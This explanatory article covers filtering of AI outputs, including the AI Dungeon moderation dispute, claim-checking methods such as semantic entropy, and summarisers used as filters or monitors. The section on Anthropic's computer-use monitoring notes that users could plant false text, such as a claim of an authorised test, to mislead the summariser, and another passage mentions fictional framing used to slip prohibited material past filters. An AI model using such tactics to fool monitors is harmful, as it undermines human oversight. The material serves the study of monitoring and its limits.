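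The content of a story is harder to classify than its genre. On the same 300 conversations, o4-mini found 94% of the requests for fiction but only 69% of those for sexually explicit material. The sample probably contained only about 30 explicit requests, so the 69% figure is rough. The researchers also agreed less often about what was explicit than about what was fiction. Some filters avoid part of this difficulty by using a deliberately simple rule. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which someone was injured.

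### AI Dungeon, April to August 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which players type what their characters do and a language model writes what happens next. Its developer, the Utah company Latitude, used OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021. Everything in the game was fiction, so recognising fiction could not help Latitude decide what to block, and it had to decide which stories were unacceptable even as fiction.

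Latitude gives its own account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. In early 2021 the company learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and it raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit such content, and Latitude agreed with the change. But OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure games. Latitude believed it might be shut down if it did not comply, so it rushed out its own filter.

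Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports OpenAI's account that the company discovered the stories through a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately. The article also describes an earlier filter, an optional "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that it improved the game's erotic writing, because the remaining suggestions used more analogies and euphemisms.

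Latitude turned on the new filter on 26 April without telling players, and explained it in a blog post the next day. The rule, as quoted by Utah Business, covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors and expressly included fantasy content. Players soon found that the filter blocked much more. According to TechSpot, it censored the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", which combines an age with a phrase that can be sexual. That combination would trigger a filter that matched words, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first version as a blocklist.

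Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports more examples. The filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle after the player used a swearword. It also blocked scenes of a parent hugging the children goodbye before work. Players posted screenshots of other stories that it should have flagged but didn't. These examples cannot establish an error rate, but Latitude acknowledges that false positives made it hard even for players who understood the policy to write stories.

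The mistakes mattered more because the first version banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. Latitude says it also had to review stories by hand to satisfy OpenAI, including stories players had never published. It said at the time that moderators would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might look through a player's other stories if it looked correct. About 31% of a leaked sample of 188,000 adventures contained words that suggested sexually explicit content. Vice quotes one player who used the game to deal with being sexually assaulted as a child, and who compared the discovery to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom.

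Some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Latitude had further trained the model on data that turned out to contain unsafe material. It removed that material and trained a new model, but says that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data and so kept introducing such content into players' stories. A filter that checks the finished story cannot be used to identify who is responsible for a passage unless the service records which words came from the player.

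On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling data to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. Training a classifier to protect children created a further risk to players' privacy.

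In August Latitude ended manual moderation and agreed with OpenAI that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Techdirt reports that this reduced wrongful blocks and suspensions, though the replacement was slower. Latitude's own content rules still applied. The company has since changed its main AI provider. It says that no human moderates unpublished stories and that players now rarely have trouble with its filters, though it gives no figures for this.

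### Where developers draw the line

Many of the players who complained accepted that Latitude had to moderate some content, but they objected to the false alarms, to strangers reading private writing, and to the possibility that the rules would keep expanding. Their case for wider permission in fiction is strongest for stories about violence, abuse or adult sexuality, because a writer may need to depict these things to understand or condemn them. A private draft also has no audience to mislead or offend, so blocking it hinders the writer and may protect nobody.

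That reasoning does not apply to usable instructions, because a private reader can follow them as easily as a public one. Sexual content involving minors is more disputed. TechSpot quotes one player who asked how the filter would protect any real person. Latitude and OpenAI rejected the idea that such content is harmful only if it has a real victim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Banning all such stories also means moderators don't have to work out whether a character represents a real child.

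Developers' policies differ much more on adult fiction. During the dispute, Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult sexual content, violence and profanity, while OpenAI's filter excluded sex and fantasy violence from the same game. OpenAI's position has since shifted, and Gupta and colleagues cite press reports that it plans to allow erotic content. Latitude's policies still banned content depicting the sexual exploitation of children when it published its account in 2023.

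People also use fictional framing to try to get prohibited material past filters, so a developer cannot treat the word "story" in a request as evidence that the answer is safe. A filter for a writing service can use the request to determine whether violence or false statements are part of a story, but it should still block harmful instructions that a reader could follow. It would pass a thriller in which a chemist poisons a rival, but block the same thriller if the chemist explained how to make the poison.

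## Can a filter catch implausible claims?

A filter has to examine the claims in an answer, because the answer's style can't show whether a court ruling it cites is real. The simplest way is to ask a language model how plausible each claim sounds. This would catch a claim that someone can become fluent in Mandarin after a weekend's study. But a plausibility score measures how well a claim fits what people already believe, or what a model has often read, so a false claim can still score very well.

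### Plausible errors and surprising truths

The claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity sounds plausible because most people know him for that theory. It is false, since the prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. The true claim that a day on Venus lasts longer than a year there sounds much less plausible. A filter that ranks claims this way cannot flag the false claim as implausible without also flagging the true one.

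Implausible claims are still false more often than plausible ones, so the score has some value. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false, and a filter flags the 100 that sound least plausible. If 60 of those are false, the filter's precision is 60%, compared with 5% for flagging claims at random. But its recall is only 12%, and the 440 errors it misses are the ones that sound right. Users might have doubted many of the 60 it caught, even without the filter.

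Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a convincing error from their own company. A message drafted by AI credited a lawyer with an appeal decision he had written about, though he had never argued the case. The sentence read naturally, and the company sent the message. Such errors are harder to notice when the text around them is accurate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, point out that when readers can easily confirm 95% of a text, they tend to take the other 5% on trust.

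Developers therefore use methods that compare a claim with a source text, search results, or the model's other answers to the same question.

### Checking claims against a source

An entailment check needs a source text that the answer is supposed to follow, such as a contract or a medical report. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. The filter splits the answer into separate claims and uses a model to judge whether the source entails each one. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, prompts the model to use only the facts in the document, reason briefly step by step, and finish with "YES" or "NO".

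Checking a claim against a source shows whether the source supports it, so an accepted claim is only as reliable as the source. If the source is the Nobel committee's citation, the check rejects the claim that Einstein won the prize for relativity. It also rejects the true claim that he played the violin, because the citation doesn't mention it. If the source is a web page that wrongly credits relativity, the check accepts the error.

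The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In November 2026 the best published system scored 79.45%, and Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models. The difference is far too small to matter. Outsiders can't rerun GauntletScore, but Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

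GauntletScore caught 77.2% of the unsupported claims and accepted 81.9% of the supported ones. One of its three models, used alone, caught 66.6% and accepted 89.1%. The errors add up over a long answer. If an answer made ten supported claims and the checker's errors were independent, GauntletScore would accept all ten about 14% of the time, and the single model about 32% of the time. A service that blocked an answer whenever any claim failed would therefore block most of the fully supported answers of that length.

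Both methods were also less accurate on long sources. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell from 81.0% on sources under 200 words to 77.4% on those of 800 words or more, while the single model's fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. The single model did especially badly on summaries of full news articles, where it caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33, often because it read a summary one sentence at a time and found the one wrong detail.

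Every leading system scored only about 60% on ExpertQA, a dataset built from questions that specialists curated. This suggests entailment checks are weak on specialist subjects, but the dataset's labels may partly explain the low scores. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined 100 ExpertQA examples. They judged 14 ambiguous and changed at least seven labels from unsupported to supported.

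Seo and colleagues found that, of 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. After they corrected or removed these, the macro F1 score of OpenAI's o1 (the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the researchers checked only the labels that language models had disagreed with. But people also found the task hard, with two annotators initially agreeing on only 52.4% of the disputed examples.

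The choice of checking model can matter more than the factors above. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared models' verdicts on 80 claims with the researchers' own. A general language model's verdicts differed from the researchers' on five claims. Those of a smaller model built specially for entailment differed on 32 in one set-up and 12 in another.

### Searching for evidence

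Someone who asks a chatbot about Einstein usually supplies no source, so the filter has to find one. A retrieval check splits the answer into claims, searches the web or a database for each, and uses a model to assess whether the results support it. Suppose the answer is "Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879 and won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity." It makes four claims: the place of birth, the year of birth, the prize, and the reason for it. A search should support the first three, which gives the answer a factual precision of 3/4.

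FActScore, an influential early version of this method, calculates its score this way. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind it: nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and information in the sources doesn't conflict. On the open web, information often does conflict. Equal weighting is also risky, because a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong birthplace. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot represent order or grouping. An answer could describe every step of a first-aid procedure correctly but in the wrong order, and still get full marks.

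In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of unsupported claims that such checkers accept. They used two collections of long answers, VeriFastScore (22,532 claims) and FaStFact-Bench (6,954 claims labelled by people). The table gives this share for each system, so lower is better.

| System | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 74.2% | 61.5% |
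| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore's own checker | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Without a search, a model has to judge a claim from memory. In these tests the models strongly tended to accept claims, so in effect they were scoring plausibility. Searching helps only if the model uses the results well. SAFE made over 100 searches per answer, yet on FaStFact-Bench it accepted more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did without searching. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer, a much smaller model, to decide when to search and to reuse what it finds for related claims. It had the highest macro F1 in the comparison on both collections (73.4 and 74.1), but still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

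EAVer, which rates its confidence in each claim before deciding whether to search, was least accurate when its confidence was moderate. On VeriFastScore, it correctly judged 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 80.4% of low-confidence claims, and only 67.3% of those in between. Low-confidence claims often contain a rare name or technical term, which makes the search precise, while half-familiar claims lead to vague searches and confusing results. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so the relevant pages contain both years.

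A filter can easily check a claim about an obscure subject only if someone has written about it where the filter can search. A retrieval check could do little to verify a claim about a small company's internal accounts or last night's village council meeting.

### Repairing an answer

Some systems use the evidence to correct the answer. IBM's *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into claims, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, and retrieves passages about them. A model then estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. FactCorrector combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true, starting from 0.5. It labels a claim true if the result is above 0.5, false if below, and unverified if exactly 0.5, as when the search finds nothing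 relevant.

A second model receives the original answer, the false claims with the evidence about them, and the unverified claims. It rewrites the answer to correct the false claims and leave out the unverified ones. FactCorrector scores the new version and keeps it only if its factual precision has risen. This repeats until the score reaches a target or stops improving. In a worked example, two claims were true, two false and one unverified. The rewrite raised factual precision from 0.42 to 0.93, although one claim was still wrong.

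Precision alone can overstate how well a system repairs an answer, because it rises whether the system corrects a doubtful claim or deletes it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore also measure how much supported content remains, and report that their method improves precision while keeping answers relevant. But the program that scores the corrected answers also guides the corrections. If it misreads a passage, the system can introduce an error and then count it as an improvement.

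### Asking the model again

Checking whether a model agrees with itself needs no source and no search. If the model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time. If it is guessing, its answers should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of this variation. Their method has three steps:

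1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. The filter calculates the entropy of the clusters, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread among different meanings.

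In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers that fall in a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln(p)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a learned society first met, and it answers Leeds seven times, York twice and Hull once. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would give −1 × ln 1 = 0.

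A filter with an entropy threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer "Leeds" in the first case, even if Leeds was correct. It would pass any answer that the model repeated ten times. If a model always replies that Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity, the entropy is 0 and the filter passes the error.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The second model put these in different clusters, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

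Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with models from 2023. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while a similar measure based only on wording averaged 0.69. They designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and say that it does not address errors a model makes consistently.

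Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested consistent and varying errors separately on science and trivia questions, with 15 samples per question. Depending on the model and the questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that the model repeated every time.

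That collapse was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues chose the second group for its lack of variation. The score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers vary and so look more doubtful than the repeated errors. Their other results are more informative. Detectors that didn't rely on repeated answers, including some that read the model's internal activations, also did worse on the repeated errors. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, checking whether samples agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

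A second model can catch some of the errors that a model repeats every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first one's answers and trained a detector on the activations of both. This raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.81 on science questions and from 0.85 to 0.93 on trivia.

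Long answers take more work to check, because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Their 21 biographies contained 150 claims, about seven each. With two questions per claim, a filter would need more than 40 extra answers to check one biography. The method did better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

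Errors also become harder to detect once a long answer has gone wrong. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied runs of consecutive unsupported claims in answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and later claims outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one. Chakrabarti argues that entropy falls because each new word depends on the text so far, including anything invented. A model that has wrongly placed a scientist at the University of Vienna may then name a Viennese supervisor with little uncertainty.

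Chakrabarti also found that unsupported claims became more frequent towards the end of an answer, and more steeply so in larger models. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the estimated rate was 11% at the start, and the reported increase implies about 28% by the end. The paper's title overstates the problem, since the smallest model started at 63%. But a filter that samples only the opening of a long answer would check its most reliable part.

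### Forecasts and new findings

All of these methods depend on what people have already written, whether in a source, on the web or in the model's training data. A filter can't check a forecast such as "the central bank will cut interest rates in March" against any record until March. It can confirm that a named economist made the prediction. Getting the same answer in ten samples would show only that the model produces this forecast consistently.

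Some systems do not score such statements. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) presents this as a correction to earlier methods that treated every claim as checkable. In ordinary use, GauntletScore lists forecasts and opinions without scoring them. Omitting the score is better than giving a meaningless one, but an answer can then pass every check even though its main conclusion was never examined.

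New scientific claims are harder to set aside, because they look like ordinary statements of fact. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. A retrieval check at the time would have found textbooks that blamed stress and excess acid, and FactCorrector would probably have "corrected" the claim to match them. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly argues that statistical measures such as entropy cannot justify a new explanation, because they measure how well a statement fits patterns in earlier text. A model can also produce an invalid explanation with great confidence.

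A filter can still check the parts of such an answer that are on record. For the ulcer claim, it could confirm that the cited study exists, that it included the stated number of patients, and that the researchers found the bacterium in most of those with ulcers. Further experiments were needed to determine whether the bacterium caused the ulcers.

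## What does a summarising step remove, and what does it add?

Some developers show users a summary of a model's answer instead of the original, so the summariser acts as the filter. Others have a classifier or human reviewer judge from the summary whether the original was acceptable.

In both cases developers hope the summary will keep the claims and drop any loaded tone or irrelevant framing. The invented answer to the person with epilepsy was "You've done brilliantly! Trust your body and stop the tablets today." A summary might read "The answer advises the user to stop taking the tablets today." Without the praise, a reviewer can see at once that this is medical advice to stop a drug. Similarly, a summary of a thriller chapter could state that it contains a working method for making a poison, which pages of dialogue might have hidden.

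The summary helps the user with epilepsy much less, because it keeps the advice, and following it carries the same risk of seizures. Neutral wording may even make the advice more convincing, because some readers would have distrusted the gushing original. To leave the advice out, the summariser would have to identify it as dangerous, which is what a classifier has to do.

A summary can also remove framing that the reader needs. Suppose a user asks for a mock news report about a cure for the common cold, and the summariser condenses the report to "Scientists have found a cure for the common cold." The summary turns a story that the user requested into a false statement.

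### Reasoning that users see only in summary

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the largest AI companies usually show users at most a summary of it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for developers who run its downloadable gpt-oss models, says that raw reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal things such as the developer's private instructions to the model. OpenAI therefore tells developers not to show raw reasoning to users and recommends a summary instead. In ChatGPT, a summariser model condenses the reasoning and blocks harmful content in the same step.

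Developers who use OpenAI's models through its online interface get a summary of the model's reasoning only if they ask for one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which someone asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, while the summary is more than 70 and includes the thought that a hint of Parisian charm might be nice. A user can't tell whether the model considered this or the summariser added it.

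Anthropic has restricted access to its models' reasoning over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. On the newest models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. Some of these models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer, where it would easily bypass the summariser. Google likewise offers optional "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' reasoning.

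These summaries of a model's reasoning don't change the final answer, which the user sees in full. If the answer contains dangerous advice, summarising the reasoning behind it doesn't keep that advice from the user. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a user who never sees the original reasoning can't check this.

### Summaries for reviewers

A person reviewing a summary can often go back to the original, which makes errors easier to correct. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that allows this. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it needed to detect misuse that might look innocent one request at a time. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site, but someone who asks thousands of times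 could be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately would treat the click as harmless in both cases.

The system first uses a model to summarise each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and images, in a few hundred tokens. Each summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report sorts the user's activity by type, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions.

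Anthropic can't always tell from a report alone which users to investigate, so Sumers and colleagues also give the summariser definitions of several levels of harm, with examples, and have it assign one. They also instruct it to flag harmful behaviour that the definitions don't mention. This worked in at least one case, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed. A reviewer who agrees that a report points to a violation then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

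Anthropic staff compared a varied sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These error rates are low, but if they held for every user, a report based on 200 summaries would still draw on about eight inaccurate ones and four with important omissions. Errors may be more common where they matter most, because a summary of a very long document can easily leave out the one line that makes the interaction harmful.

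A user trying to avoid detection could also write text meant to mislead the summariser, such as a false claim that the task is an authorised test. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder. Sumers and colleagues say that they measured the reports' precision and recall against reviewers' decisions and that the reports were highly reliable, but they don't publish the figures. Reviewers also start from the reports, so they would rarely discover misuse that the summaries left out.

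### Apple's news alerts, 2024 to 2025

In Anthropic's system, a wrong summary may waste a reviewer's time or hide a violation. When users read the summaries, a wrong one can mislead them. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices, condenses several notifications from one app into a line or two. In November 2024 it combined three *New York Times* alerts on an iPhone into a summary that read, in part, "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him.

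In December, days after the feature reached the UK, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The same notification accurately summarised two other stories, one about Syria and one about South Korea. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, so readers could reasonably believe the BBC had reported the false claim. The BBC complained to Apple. In early January, before Luke Littler had played in the final of the world darts championship, another summary stated that he had won the title.

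Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when a notification was a summary. On 16 January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its iPhone software, and it extended the suspension to all users later that month. It also put the remaining summaries in italics. Apple restored news summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26, which lets users choose which kinds of app to include and warns them that summarising may change the meaning of headlines. The italics and the warning give readers a reason to be careful, but they don't make the summaries more accurate, so readers still have to open a story to check its summary.

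Apple was summarising alerts written by journalists, but the same kind of error can occur when a summariser condenses an accurate answer from a chatbot. The tone did not reveal the error, because "Netanyahu arrested" is no ruder or more emotional than an accurate headline about the warrant. The false claim was also plausible on a day when the warrant was in the news.

An entailment check might have caught this error, since a warrant for someone's arrest does not entail that the arrest has happened. Summaries suit such checks because the source is always available. The checks would still miss some errors, as GauntletScore did with summaries of news articles.

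### Claims that grow in the summary

Most summary errors are less obvious than a false report of an arrest. For example, a summary might change "the drug helped the patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients". In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries, which ten models produced from 200 abstracts and 100 full articles in leading scientific and medical journals.

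They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category (such as "parental warmth is protective"), described the results in the present tense as if they held beyond the people studied, or recommended an action. They compared the share of summaries that contained such a conclusion with the share of original texts that did. The table gives their results for 100 medical abstracts, summarised in response to either a simple request or one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

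| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the models tested with both requests, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They haven't tested this, and another wording might work better, but a developer who adds "be accurate" to a summariser's instructions should check that it helps.

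Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, did help. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Developers can often change this setting, but people using a chatbot's ordinary website usually can't.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are minor. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and the summary changed this to "is associated". Many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. Other changes could affect treatment. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the comparison and the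 duration, and added a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's quoted conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio. For the medical abstracts, the share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose from 20% in the originals to 89% in the summaries. This is still a very large increase, to about four and a half times the original share.

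Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The models might have compared better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

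The newer models in the study mostly generalised more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. All ten models are now out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the method can still be used to test them.

Other measurements suggest that errors vary widely between systems. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier comparison of news summaries, in which the share that misrepresented the source ranged from 15% for OpenAI's models to 34% for Google's Gemini. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness, meaning that a summary says only what its source supports. Prompting a model to reason step by step before it summarised helped only in some set-ups.

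The same paper reports that methods whose summaries were closer in meaning to a reference summary tended to be less faithful to the source, with a correlation of −0.685. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.014 implies only about a dozen data points and another model judged the faithfulness. A developer who chose a summariser by how closely its summaries matched reference summaries could end up with one whose summaries contain more invented content.

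### Do summaries become too neutral?

A summariser that removes emotional language from a rant may be doing what the developer wanted. If it does the same to a customer's complaint or a distressed message, the reader loses information. Sentiment drift is the shift of summaries towards a more neutral tone than their sources. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is caused by preference training, in which people choose between pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer.

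Krasitskii and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They kept only source texts with a clearly positive or negative tone, and also used translations to cover eight languages in all. First they trained the models on example summaries. Then they applied preference training in its usual form, in which a second model learns from people's choices to give each summary a reward. The training program adjusts the summariser to maximise

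average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the summariser's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is 0 if they haven't moved at all. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The researchers scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier and calculated the variance of the scores, which is low when the summaries have a similar tone.

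| Stage | Penalty strength β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 0.210 | – |
| After preference training | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| After preference training | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| After preference training | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The paper's abstract gives the fall as 30–40%, but none of these three results is in that range. Variance is also an indirect measure of neutrality, because it would fall to 0 if every summary became equally cheerful. Two other results give better evidence of a shift towards neutral wording. Three people rated 50 pairs of summaries, and the average score for emotional expression dropped from 3.4 before preference training to 2.1 after it. The summaries' sentiment scores also moved further from those of their sources.

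Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the loss of emotion to the penalty, arguing that it discourages rare and unpredictable words, which often carry emotion. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula. The penalty discourages movement away from the starting model, which has the highest variance, so a stronger penalty should keep more of the original emotion. In the table, however, a stronger penalty goes with less emotion.

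The conflict is clearer in the solution to the formula. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes summary y, and R(y) is its reward, the best possible summariser writes y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

As β grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the summariser becomes more like the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write an emotional summary, with a reward of 0.8, or a neutral one, with a reward of 1.0. After training, the odds in favour of the neutral summary are e^(0.2/β) to 1, so the share of emotional summaries is about 2% when β is 0.05, 12% when it is 0.10 and 27% when it is 0.20. The reward causes this drift towards neutral summaries and the penalty limits it, so with a still stronger penalty the share would approach the original 50%.

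Real training doesn't reach the best possible solution, so the reported pattern could still occur. For instance, a weakly restrained model might have drifted into odd wording that the sentiment classifier scored erratically. But the paper would need evidence for such a cause, and its evidence for its own explanation is weak. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. In their results, however, the positive and negative shares add up to 1 separately for the reward, the penalty and a third part of the training method. The 82% therefore seems to be the negative share of the penalty's own effect. It doesn't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty.

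Other results in the paper don't match its text. It states that drift is worse in Finnish and Hungarian than in languages with simpler word forms, but it lists a higher variance for both (0.163 and 0.175) than for English (0.121). *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), which the same researchers released two months earlier, used the same models and datasets but reported variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 at the three penalty strengths. It attributed 62% of the suppression to the penalty. The earlier paper defines variance within a text instead of across the dataset, which might explain the different scale, but two of its comparisons use the later paper's figure of 0.121.

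The results are best treated as preliminary until someone else repeats the experiment. Preference training plausibly makes summaries more neutral, and the human ratings suggest that it does. The size and cause of the effect are uncertain, as is whether it occurs in today's much larger models.

If both this work and that of Peters and Chin-Yee hold up, preference training could make a summary calmer and more confident than its source. That would be a problem in a filter that relies on tone. A worried post about a possible side effect could become a flat statement that the drug causes it, with no wording that a sentiment classifier would flag.

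### Scoring before or after summarising

A developer who wants both a summariser and a classifier has to decide which to run first. The table gives invented toxicity scores for three texts and their summaries.

| Original | Summary | Score of original | Score of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot would ask that. Restart the router." | "Restarting the router may help." | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| "You've done brilliantly! Trust your body and stop the tablets today." | "The user should stop taking the tablets today." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
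| "A court has issued a warrant for the minister's arrest." | "Minister arrested." | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the first answer for its insult when it scores the original, but passes it when it scores the summary, because the summariser has removed the insult. Which result is right depends on what the user will read. If the user gets only the summary, blocking it withholds harmless advice about a router. If the user gets the original and only the filter uses the summary, the insult reaches the user.

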